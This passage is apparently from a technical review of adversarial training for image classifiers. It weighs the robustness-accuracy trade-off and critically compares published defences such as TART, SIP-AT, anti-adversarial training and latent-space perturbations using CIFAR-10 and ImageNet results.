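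But Stutz and colleagues' definition removes much more than this one trade-off. A classifier that always chooses the most probable class has no adversarial examples under their definition, whatever the data look like. The definition also doesn't cover images with zero probability under the data distribution, which by their own account are what ordinary pixel attacks produce. They acknowledge that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

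Tsipras and colleagues start from perturbations that people should ignore. The attack's small shift in each weak feature seems to be such a perturbation. If human judgment determines the correct label, the attack doesn't change that label, so the classifier's answer shouldn't change either.

The problem with this defence is that people who ignore the weak features would have to choose the label from the strong feature, which matches the correct label only 95% of the time. If their choice defined the correct label, the strong feature would always be right and the trade-off would disappear. The labels in the model must therefore come from elsewhere, such as a record of which animal was in front of the camera, which stays the same when the picture is altered. So the trade-off is real if the task is to recover the original label, but not if it is to give the best label for the altered input.

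### How far the ideal boundary moves

Adversarial training requires the original label even where a perturbation has made the other class more probable. This can move the best decision boundary away from the Bayes boundary, where the two classes are equally probable. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that, in any bounded region, the distance between the best robust classifier and the Bayes classifier is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Distance here means the furthest that any point in one classifier's region for a class lies from the other classifier's region for that class.

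The one-dimensional case shows why the boundary moves. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the densities of the classes on the left and right, each weighted by how common the class is. The best robust boundary t satisfies

ρ₁(t − ε) = ρ₀(t + ε),

because moving t slightly to the right protects examples of the left class at t − ε but exposes examples of the right class at t + ε.

Suppose that 80% of the data come from a normal distribution centred at −1 and 20% from one centred at +1, both with standard deviation 1. The Bayes boundary is at 0.69, and the best robust boundary for a perturbation budget ε is at 0.69/(1 − ε). With a budget of 0.1, the boundary moves to 0.77 and clean accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points, because the two classes are almost equally common near the Bayes boundary. With a budget of 0.5, the boundary moves to 1.39, which lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust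 accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%.

The theorem is less informative about image classifiers. It assumes that the data have positive density everywhere, which rules out data on a low-dimensional manifold. Its constants also depend on the data, and in the smooth case the constant typically grows linearly with the input dimension.

A small movement of the boundary can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the Tsipras model, a typical example is only 0.035 from the Bayes boundary in ℓ∞ distance, so moving the boundary by the budget of 0.06 could put most examples on the wrong side. The Tsipras theorem covers every classifier, so flexibility alone doesn't remove the trade-off. Morris and colleagues instead describe the result as a limit on linear classifiers and argue that more flexible ones can be both robust and accurate.

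### Training that tries to preserve the label

If some training perturbations change the correct label, adversarial training partly amounts to training on wrong labels. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, try to avoid this. They define a *calibrated robust error* by comparing the model's answer with the correct label of the perturbed image. Writing f for the model and y\*(x) for the correct label of x, an example counts as an error under each definition if

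ordinary: f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ in Δ

calibrated: f(x + δ) ≠ y\*(x + δ) for some δ in Δ.

The calibrated robust error counts both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Huang and colleagues prove that it is at least as large as the ordinary robust error, provided the model's boundary differs from the true one. The condition is needed because a perfect classifier has a calibrated error of zero, but its ordinary robust error is above zero whenever an attacker can change the correct label.

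Nobody can compute y\* for every perturbed image, so the method approximates it. An attack produces a perturbation δ. A second network then produces a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the classifier trains on x + M⊙δ, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask network is trained to keep the classifier's output on the masked image close to its output on the fully perturbed one, and to keep the classifier predicting the original label. β₁ sets the weight of the second goal.

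The table shows results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. C&W is PGD with a different loss function, and the calibrated networks in the table were also trained with C&W.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust, PGD with 100 steps | Robust, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.1% | 55.8% | 54.2% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.1% | 54.5% |
| Calibrated, β₁ = 0.05 | 86.4% | 58.7% | 56.0% |
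| Calibrated, β₁ = 0.1 | 87.4% | 57.3% | 55.6% |
| Calibrated, β₁ = 0.3 | 89.3% | 53.2% | 52.6% |

The two smaller settings improve on PGD training in every column, while the largest setting has higher clean accuracy but lower robustness. Part of the improvement comes from the training attack. When Huang and colleagues used the standard loss to create the perturbations, the network with β₁ = 0.05 had 53.9% accuracy under the C&W attack, slightly below ordinary PGD training. A gradient-free attack was less effective than either attack in the table, so unusable gradients probably don't explain the robustness.

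It is less clear that the method works by preserving the correct label. The mask network uses the classifier's loss in place of y\*, so it can weaken any perturbation that fools the classifier, whether or not the perturbation changes what the image shows. Huang and colleagues say that a large β₁ weakens the perturbations. On MNIST, however, mask values were low on the digit and high on the background, as expected if the masks protect the digit's meaning. Removing the mask also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

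Even a perfect mask would only stop the classifier from learning wrong labels for images whose correct label has changed. It wouldn't teach the classifier the new labels. The main experiments measure accuracy against the original labels, so they don't show whether the classifier outputs 5 when a perturbation has turned a 3 into a 5.

### Attacked images that people also misread

The usual CIFAR-10 budget is about a tenth of the 0.3 or 0.4 changes on MNIST. To find out how often perturbations this small change the correct label, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the mistakes of a very robust network. The network had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, which left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images misclassified.

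Three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled those attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images (28% of the network's errors) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. These images often clearly showed an object of the wrong class. Most of the others showed nothing recognisable.

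Changed labels therefore don't account for most of the remaining robust error. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy only to 79.49%. Counting individual mistakes gives a somewhat larger share, since each of the three people misclassified an average of 36% of the 2,629 images.

If people labeled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. This figure doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, not the people. The sample is very small, and all three people belonged to the research team. They also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so the perturbations didn't cause all their mistakes.

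Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit by a different route. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted the loss with a formula whose simplest form is

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other symbols are fitted constants. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. The match with the human figure is suggestive, but reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations by their estimate. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates a very long way.

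The share of invalid images may also depend on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that found perturbations computed against robust networks fool people more easily. This fits the finding that robust networks' gradients tend to follow recognisable features. As networks become more robust, attacks on them may more often change what the image shows, and a benchmark that keeps the original labels would then mark more correct answers as wrong.

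## Do defences that choose the perturbation's direction improve the trade-off?

Calibrated training weakens some of the training perturbations and gains clean accuracy. Several other methods also use ordinary pixel attacks but choose which images, pixels or directions to perturb, and their networks often have higher clean accuracy. Higher clean accuracy alone doesn't mean the trade-off is better, since training with a smaller budget ε raises it too. A method improves the trade-off only if its networks are more robust than ordinary adversarially trained networks with the same clean accuracy.

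Some researchers choose directions using the data manifold, and others use the pixels that are important to a person or a trained network. A third group uses classification directions, which depend only on whether a perturbation raises or lowers the loss. In all the tests below, the attacker could change any pixel.

### Why opposite restrictions can have the same effect

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ‖g‖₁ the sum of its absolute values. By the same reasoning as for a linear classifier, the worst small perturbation under the ℓ∞ rule raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises roughly

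average loss on clean images + ε × average of ‖g‖₁.

The second term penalises sensitivity to the pixels. There are several ways to halve it without changing ε:

- Perturb only half of the images. The average penalty halves if the gradients are about equally large in both halves.
- Perturb only some pixels, leaving out those that account for half of ‖g‖₁.
- Perturb three quarters of the images to raise the loss and one quarter to lower it. The net penalty is (¾ − ¼)ε‖g‖₁.

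To this approximation, each has the same average strength as ordinary adversarial training with half the budget. It also doesn't matter which half of the images is left unperturbed, or whether the attacker can change the more important pixels or the less important ones, provided each group accounts for half of the gradient. Two methods can therefore restrict the attacker in opposite ways and both raise clean accuracy.

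The approximation leaves out any effect of direction on what the network learns, and this effect can be large. In the example with birds and insects, suppose the attacker used in training can change only wing length, by up to 0.2. The best classifier against this attacker uses only the beak, and has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy against an attacker who can change both features. If the training attacker can change only the beak, the best classifier uses wing length and has 80% clean and 78% robust accuracy.

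An experiment has to separate the direction of the training perturbations from their strength. One could train ordinary networks with several smaller perturbation budgets, plot their trade-off curve and check whether the new method lies above it. One could also perturb a random half of the images or pixels. The main comparisons in the papers below include neither test, though some contain partial substitutes.

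### Leaving out perturbations that point off the manifold

Yi, Lai and Li (2026) argue in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* that perturbations pointing away from the data manifold distort the decision boundary, which reduces clean accuracy. On-manifold training avoids such perturbations by changing latent codes. TART, the method Yi, Lai and Li propose, instead computes ordinary pixel perturbations and then uses only half of them.

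TART first estimates the tangent space at each training image, the set of directions in which a small step stays on the manifold. For CIFAR-10, an autoencoder compresses each image into 128 numbers. TART varies one number at a time, decodes the results and finds the main direction in which the decoded images differ. These 128 directions span the estimated tangent space.

During training, TART perturbs every image in a batch using seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. It then measures how much of each perturbation's length lies in the tangent space. The network trains on the perturbed versions of images at or above the batch median for this measure, and on the unaltered versions of the others.

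The remaining perturbations still point mostly off the manifold. For an ordinary VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, Yi and colleagues measured angles of 57° to 81° between the perturbations and the tangent space, with an average of 74°. Even at 57°, the component perpendicular to the tangent space is 84% as long as the whole perturbation. A random direction would be about 78° from a 128-dimensional subspace, so the average perturbation is only slightly closer to the tangent space than a random direction is. An adversarially trained network might give smaller angles. TART never removes the off-manifold part of a perturbation, so it mainly changes which images the attack perturbs.

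Yi and colleagues support their choice with a theorem that a classifier's error on clean images differs from its error on the training images by at most four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The errors lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below ¼. If real images lie exactly on a manifold and perturbed ones lie off it, the distance is 1 however short the perturbations are. Replacing half of the perturbed images with clean ones reduces it to ½, whichever half is replaced, so the theorem gives no reason to select images by their tangential component.

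The next table shows results for a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training perturbations | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images, full budget | 81.53% | 35.89% |
| The 75% with the largest tangential component | 82.14% | 36.79% |
| The 50% with the largest tangential component (TART) | 83.47% | 36.58% |
| All images, budget proportional to tangential component | 83.38% | 36.08% |

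TART improves both clean and robust accuracy over its baseline. Clean accuracy rises as TART perturbs fewer images, as it would with a weaker training attack, but a weaker attack wouldn't usually cause the slight rise in robust accuracy. Yi and colleagues also saw these gains when they added TART to other kinds of adversarial training, such as TRADES.

The baseline is weak, however. Yi and colleagues trained for 100 epochs without random cropping or flipping, because TART computes each image's tangent space in advance and altering the image would make the stored tangent space wrong. Adversarial training is especially prone to overfitting, and training this long on the same unaltered images probably causes it. Mixing in clean images could reduce the overfitting and so improve both clean and robust accuracy. Choosing half of the images at random might then work as well as using the half that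 TART selects.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, TART raised clean accuracy from 49.94% to 53.19%. Robust accuracy fell from 25.34% to 25.11%, about as much as it varied between runs. TART again did better than its baseline, but the comparison doesn't show whether a smaller budget would have done the same.

The best evidence that the selection matters comes from artificial data. Yi and colleagues placed points on a hemisphere, divided its surface into classes and embedded it in up to 400 dimensions. They compared TART with a reversed version that perturbs the points with the smallest tangential components. Both versions trained on the quarter of the data with the largest components and the quarter with the smallest, but TART perturbed only the former and the reversed version only the latter. TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in all 18 settings. With 100 dimensions, four classes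 and a budget of 0.03, for example, it reached 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, against 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed version.

Both versions perturb the same share of the images, so the choice of images must matter for these data. But the classes are regions of the surface, so a perturbation along the surface can move a point towards another class, while one that leaves the surface carries no information about the class. Photographs may differ in both respects. The experiment also doesn't show whether TART is better than choosing images at random, because the reversed version could be worse than random.

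### Protecting the pixels that matter

TART favours perturbations that stay closer to real images. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) instead keeps perturbations away from the most important part of the image. It builds on Ilyas and colleagues' argument that adversarial training stops a network from using features that are useful but not robust. If the training attack doesn't change the important pixels, the network can still learn some of these features.

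Their method, SIP-AT, multiplies an ordinary PGD perturbation by a mask:

δ′ = δ ⊙ (1 − M),

where M is 1 for protected pixel values and 0 for the rest. To make the mask, they compute the gradient of an adversarially trained network's output with respect to the image. They then protect the smallest set of values that accounts for at least half of the gradient's total magnitude. For a set of bird photographs, they also tried outlines of the birds drawn by people.

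The automatic mask leaves the attacker with at most half of ‖g‖₁, so by the approximation above, the training attack is about as strong as an unrestricted one with a budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255. The equivalence is rough because the mask comes from a different network. The network in training can also become more sensitive to the protected pixels, which the penalty no longer covers.

Redgrave and Czajka compared SIP-AT with PART, an earlier method that does the opposite and reduces the budget for pixels that seem unimportant. They also included friendly adversarial training, which uses the lowest-loss perturbation that fools the network. This weakens the attack without restricting its direction, so it's the closest thing in the paper to a smaller budget. The next table gives the AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. All the adversarially trained networks used a training budget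 of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| Friendly | 83.50% | 76.73% | 69.16% | 52.83% | 24.17% |
| PART | 78.48% | 73.88% | 68.73% | 57.21% | 33.84% |
| SIP-AT | 86.07% | 81.26% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

Compared with PGD training, SIP-AT gains 2.2 points of clean accuracy and loses 9.0 points of robust accuracy at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is higher than PGD training's at 1/255 but already slightly lower at 2/255. A network trained with a smaller perturbation budget would probably show the same pattern, so this result looks like a move along the trade-off curve.

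With ResNet-18, both masking methods improved on PGD training, which reached 74.39% clean accuracy and 28.40% robust accuracy at 8/255. PART reached 79.99% and 34.89%, and SIP-AT reached 82.34% and 35.10%. Their results are similar even though PART weakens the attack on unimportant pixels and SIP-AT removes it from important ones. The gains here seem to come largely from the weaker training attack that both methods use.

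The results on bird photographs were similar. A ResNet-50 trained with outlines drawn by people had 52.28% clean accuracy and 19.55% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 34.63% and 13.37% for PGD training. Friendly adversarial training did better than both, with 53.19% and 20.89%, and used no information about where the bird was. It also did better than the hand-drawn outlines at every other budget, and did so again with a second network design, DenseNet-121. The automatic masks raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy to 57.21% but lowered its robust accuracy at 4/255 to 13.67%.

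The automatic masks sometimes covered background objects as well as the bird. For example, a feeder can help a network identify a hummingbird's species, and the automatic mask may protect the feeder while the hand-drawn mask doesn't. Protecting such clues could explain why the automatic masks gave higher clean accuracy and lower robustness than the hand-drawn ones.

Redgrave and Czajka argue that losing robustness at large budgets matters less, because people can see the larger perturbations. They showed altered and unaltered bird photographs to 330 people, who rarely noticed perturbations of 1/255 but detected more than 80% of those at 8/255. Their argument applies where a person checks each image, but many classifiers run without such a check. It also doesn't change how SIP-AT compares with training on a smaller budget, which would likewise favour robustness to small perturbations.

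### Perturbing some images towards their own class

An anti-adversary is an image that training perturbs to lower the loss instead of raising it:

x + argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y).

An anti-adversary is a perturbation that makes the model more confident in an image's given label, for example that a picture labelled "cat" shows a cat. In *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, Zhou, Yang and Wu suggest using anti-adversaries for images that ordinary adversarial training handles badly. The clearest case is an image with a wrong label. An ordinary attack makes the wrong label even harder to fit, so the network may have to distort its decision boundary more. An anti-adversary makes the label easier to fit, which reduces this distortion.

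Their method computes both an adversarial and an anti-adversarial perturbation for each image. A small second network weights the two using six properties, including the image's current loss, its margin and how common its class is. This network trains on 300 correctly labelled images per class. Hard classes tend to receive more adversarial perturbations, and mislabelled images mostly receive anti-adversarial ones.

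*Adversarial Training with Anti-adversaries* (2023), a longer paper by the same researchers, calls the effect "anti-regularization". This agrees with the approximation above, in which adversarial perturbations add ε‖g‖₁ to the loss and anti-adversarial ones subtract it, so mixing the two weakens the average penalty.

Their theory uses two normally distributed classes, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. The best linear classifier gives every input feature the same weight, so training can change only the boundary's position. The next table is a calculation for a one-dimensional version of their model, not a result from the paper. The narrow class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, the wide class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the perturbation budget is 0.2.

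| Training | Boundary | Clean error, narrow class | Clean error, wide class | Average clean error | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 4.9% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Both classes adversarial | −0.24 | 3.9% | 13.1% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Narrow class anti-adversarial, wide class adversarial | −0.54 | 7.2% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 11.2% |

Adversarial training makes the harder class worse, and the anti-adversaries correct this, reducing the gap in clean error between the classes from 9.2 points to 3.0. But average clean and robust error both rise slightly. Zhou and colleagues point out that mixing the two kinds of perturbation can place the boundary in a wider range of positions, which they count as a better trade-off. However, each position has a fixed clean error and a fixed robust error, regardless of how training reached it. In this model, the choice of perturbations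 can therefore select a point on the trade-off curve but cannot improve the curve itself.

The reported results on CIFAR-10 are much better than this theory would suggest. With a PreActResNet-18, the method reached 86.1% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 84.5% and 43.6% for PGD training. Zhou and colleagues also separated the effects of direction and budget:

| Perturbation directions | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
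|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | Same for all | 84.0% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial only | Varied | 83.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial and anti-adversarial | Same for all | 85.1% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial and anti-adversarial | Varied | 86.1% | 70.7% |

This design is useful because it changes the perturbation's direction without changing the budget. If the figures are right, adding anti-adversaries raised robust accuracy by 28.9 points, which a smaller budget could not do.

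Zhou and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 71%, which is probably not right. It is close to the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached under AutoAttack with a far larger network and large amounts of synthetic data. Zhou and colleagues followed an earlier test procedure with ten attack steps, and their tables don't include AutoAttack. Training partly on perturbations that lower the loss may have produced gradients that cause a short attack to miss adversarial examples.

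The robust accuracy reported for TRADES also raises doubts. It is 50.7% after training on correct labels but 62.6% after training with a fifth of the labels wrong. Wrong labels shouldn't make a network that much more robust. Zhou and colleagues took the first figure from an earlier paper, so the two tests may have differed. Until someone tests these networks with AutoAttack, the results are weak evidence that anti-adversaries improve the trade-off.

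### Letting the output follow the perturbation

The methods discussed so far change the attack used in training. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, keep the attack at full strength and change how the network is trained to respond to it. They argue that ordinary adversarial training pushes a network to treat every perturbation as noise, even when it contains information that could help place the decision boundary.

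Wang and Liu first compared a ResNet-18's raw class scores on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. After ordinary training, the attack changed the scores more when it succeeded than when it failed, but after adversarial training, it changed them less when it succeeded. They conclude that adversarial training makes the network too insensitive to perturbations on the images where its defence fails.

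A simpler possible explanation is that the smaller change in the scores reflects which images are easy to attack, not the effect of training. An attack can succeed with a small change if the image was close to the decision boundary to begin with. Attacks also count as successful on images that the network already misclassified, which needed no change at all.

Their method, Robust Perception, adds a penalty to the usual loss. Let x′ be the attacked image, x̃ the point halfway between x and x′, and z the network's class scores. The penalty is the mean squared size of

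2[2z(x̃) − z(x) − z(x′)].

The penalty is zero when the scores at the midpoint equal the average of the scores at the two ends. The scores should therefore change at a steady rate along the perturbation instead of staying flat and then jumping. But the penalty is also zero when the scores don't change at all, so it may work by smoothing the network rather than by using the information in the perturbation.

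*Robust Alignment*, by two of the same researchers and others, develops the idea and adds a weaker attack on some images. It defines boundary samples as correctly classified images that the network misclassifies under an attack with a budget of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. It reports that, in a preliminary experiment with ResNet-18, reducing the perturbations on these images hardly changed robust accuracy, while choosing a suitable perturbation size for them improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the remaining images made the network much less robust.

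This is the most direct evidence in these papers that weakening part of the training attack can improve the trade-off, but it concerns which images to perturb rather than the direction of the perturbations. The lack of effect on robustness is also less surprising if boundary samples are a small share of the training set.

The full method also makes two randomly altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently, then attacks both and blends the results. It penalises the network if its prediction for the blend differs from its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. As written, this rule rewards the network for ignoring the perturbations. That seems to conflict with the stated aim of letting the network's response follow them, although the blending may still smooth the network.

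### How large are the gains?

Wang and Liu added Robust Perception to ReBAT, previously one of the best methods for balancing clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* also added its own method to ReBAT. The next table gives each paper's reported results for its own method, with PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
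| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.06% | 49.82% |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT with Robust Perception | 82.63% | 51.00% |
| ReBAT with Robust Alignment | 82.76% | 51.65% |

Robust Perception raises clean accuracy by 0.54 points and robust accuracy by 0.28. Because both rise and the attack is as strong as before, this would be a real but very small improvement in the trade-off. An older method, which trains the network on another network's softened predictions and averages its weights over time, is 1.43 points more accurate than Robust Perception on clean images and 1.18 points less accurate under attack. Its average of the two accuracies is slightly higher.

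Gains this small are hard to distinguish from variation between runs. In *Robust Alignment*'s ResNet-18 experiments, AutoAttack accuracy typically varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points over three runs. The same paper lists Robust Perception at 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy, lower than the 82.63% and 51.00% given above. With the lower figures, its advantage over ReBAT shrinks to 0.18 points in clean accuracy and 0.03 points in robust accuracy.

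Results across datasets give somewhat better support. Wang and Liu added their penalty to four training methods on three datasets, using ResNet-18 and ℓ∞ attacks. Clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy both rose in nine of the twelve combinations. The largest gain was on Tiny ImageNet, where one method went from 46.54% to 49.74% clean accuracy and from 17.60% to 18.84% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the larger WideResNet-34-10, the penalty raised ReBAT's clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and its robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. A small improvement in the trade-off therefore seems likely, though it probably comes from a smoother response rather than a better choice of direction.

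Differences between baselines are much larger than any of these gains. The next table compares PGD training with each new method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, listing clean accuracy before robust accuracy.

| Method | Network | PGD training | New method | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TART | WideResNet-32-10 | 81.5% / 35.9% | 83.5% / 36.6% | AutoAttack |
| SIP-AT | ResNet-18 | 74.4% / 28.4% | 82.3% / 35.1% | AutoAttack |
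| SIP-AT | WideResNet-34 | 83.9% / 45.5% | 86.1% / 36.5% | AutoAttack |
| Anti-adversaries | PreActResNet-18 | 84.5% / 43.6% | 86.1% / 70.7% | 10-step attack |
| Robust Perception | ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.2% / 48.0% | AutoAttack |
| Robust Alignment | ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% | AutoAttack |

SIP-AT raised the clean accuracy of Redgrave and Czajka's ResNet-18 by 7.9 points and its robust accuracy by 6.7 points, but the baseline was poor. Wang and Liu's ResNet-18 scored higher on both measures with ordinary PGD training than Redgrave and Czajka's did with SIP-AT. The network used to test TART is much larger than Wang and Liu's, yet its robust accuracy is about ten points lower. TART's gain of 0.7 points in robust accuracy may therefore disappear when the baseline is well trained.

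## Does robustness in one kind of direction carry over to another?

The tests in the previous section used only pixel attacks, but images may also change in other ways, such as in shape or colour. Training a network on one kind of perturbation usually gives little protection against another, and sometimes makes the network more vulnerable to the other. In this section, a "semantic" perturbation is a change to the internal values of a generative model, which alters properties of the image such as shape, colour or texture.

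### Pixel attacks and latent attacks

Lin and colleagues found that, on StyleGAN's artificial manifold, training against pixel attacks gave little protection against latent attacks, and training against latent attacks gave almost none against pixel attacks. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) found much the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. Their generative models took the class label as an input to keep the perturbed images in the right class. The pixel budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

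| Dataset | Training perturbations | Clean accuracy | Robust, pixel attack | Robust, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Pixel | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Latent | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | Both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
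| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

(They also list ImageNet results, but these are almost identical to the figures that Lin and colleagues had published, so they don't count as a separate test.)

Robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to latent attacks don't seem to conflict much. On CIFAR-10, adding latent perturbations to pixel training raised robustness to latent attacks by 20 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. A pixel-trained network is weak against latent attacks mainly because its training didn't include them.

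Latent training alone lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.9 points, although on-manifold training can raise it. The generative model may explain the difference. The flow-based latent training developed in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (Yüksel, Stich and colleagues, 2021) raised clean accuracy with the full CIFAR-10 training set, as described earlier. The gain was larger with only 5% of the training images, where accuracy rose from 64.1% to 80.4%. Random latent changes reached 70.1% there, so searching for difficult images added about ten points, compared with 0.3 points on the full training set.

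Yüksel and colleagues then attacked the latent codes of the test images. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from about 95% to 58.8%, and the latent-trained network's fell from 96.6% to 76.4%. The pixel-trained network did worst, with its accuracy falling from about 85% to 36.2%. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap between it and the ordinary network, because it also lost more points under attack (about 49, compared with about 36).

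The latent perturbations were also much larger than those in pixel training, with an average Euclidean length in pixel space of 4.61, compared with 1.13 for the pixel attack. Pixel training does not guarantee robustness to perturbations that large. But the ordinary network had no protection against perturbations of any size and still did better, so pixel training seems to have done some harm here.

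In Xiao and colleagues' table, by contrast, pixel training slightly raised accuracy under latent attack on CIFAR-10, from 3.41% to 8.51%. But both figures are close to zero, where small differences mean little. Both studies support the weaker claim that pixel training doesn't protect against latent attacks, but their results differ on whether it makes those attacks more effective.

### Coarse and fine changes

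Whether robustness carries over may depend partly on how coarse the semantic change is. In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) perturbed the activations inside BigGAN, a generative model trained on ImageNet. Perturbing its early layers alters properties such as an object's shape, while perturbing its late layers alters texture and other fine detail.

For each generated image, they searched for a perturbation that made a classifier choose a particular wrong class, raising the limit on the perturbation's size until the search succeeded. They discarded images whose true class had changed, as judged by a person who didn't know the purpose of the study. The table gives the average size of the successful perturbations, so a higher number means a more robust network.

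| Network | All layers | First six layers | Middle six layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 pixel attacks | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ pixel attacks | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4, no adversarial training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Dunn and colleagues conclude that pixel training is counterproductive against semantic perturbations, but their figures support this only for coarse changes. In the first six layers, perturbations about a third as large as those needed to fool the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the pixel-trained networks. In the last six, the pixel-trained networks withstood perturbations 14 to 19 times as large as the ordinary ResNet-50 did. When perturbations could use every layer, the ordinary ResNet-50 was by far the easiest to fool. EfficientNet-B4 matched the pixel-trained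 networks in that test without any adversarial training, although its architecture and training differ in other ways too.

The averages are rough because the search missed many smaller perturbations. It needed an average size of 36 when it could perturb all layers and 21 when it could perturb only the middle six, even though the wider search could also have used any perturbation of the middle layers.

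Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rely mostly on texture, while pixel training makes a network rely more on coarser features. Some of these features may also be unreliable, such as a background that often appears with one class. On MNIST, whose images are small and simple, pixel training did not affect robustness to coarse changes.

### Why pixel training might neglect the manifold

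Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions. In their theoretical model, the two classes have normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. Training estimates the mean and variance along each direction, and the classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance.

Let λ be the true variance along one direction. Let L be a penalty on the attacker for using a large perturbation, so that a higher L means a weaker attack. Adversarial training then multiplies the estimated variance by

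½ + 1/(Lλ) + √(¼ + 1/(Lλ)).

With L = 10, this factor is 1.19 for a direction with variance 1 and 13.7 for one with variance 0.01. The estimated means don't change, so the classifier's weight falls by 16% along the first direction and by 93% along the second. Adversarial training mostly removes the response to directions in which the data hardly vary. Srinivas and colleagues proposed the same for image networks.

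Part of this conclusion follows from the model's assumptions. The model assumes an attacker who tries to make an input improbable, whether or not this changes the class, and the easiest way to do that is to move the input along a low-variance direction. A real attacker wants a wrong answer and may prefer a direction in which the data vary more. The accuracies measured under latent attack are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

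### Training against many kinds of change at once

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover many directions with a single perturbation set. They limited how different the altered image looks instead of how much its pixels change. Nobody can compute human perception exactly, so they used LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network. The network processes both images, and φ(x) is the list of its activations for image x after rescaling. The distance is

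d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) trains a classifier on the worst-case image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. LPIPS compares two images by the activations they produce in a neural network, which in PAT is either a separate AlexNet or the classifier being trained. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of original and altered images from seven attacks. The LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

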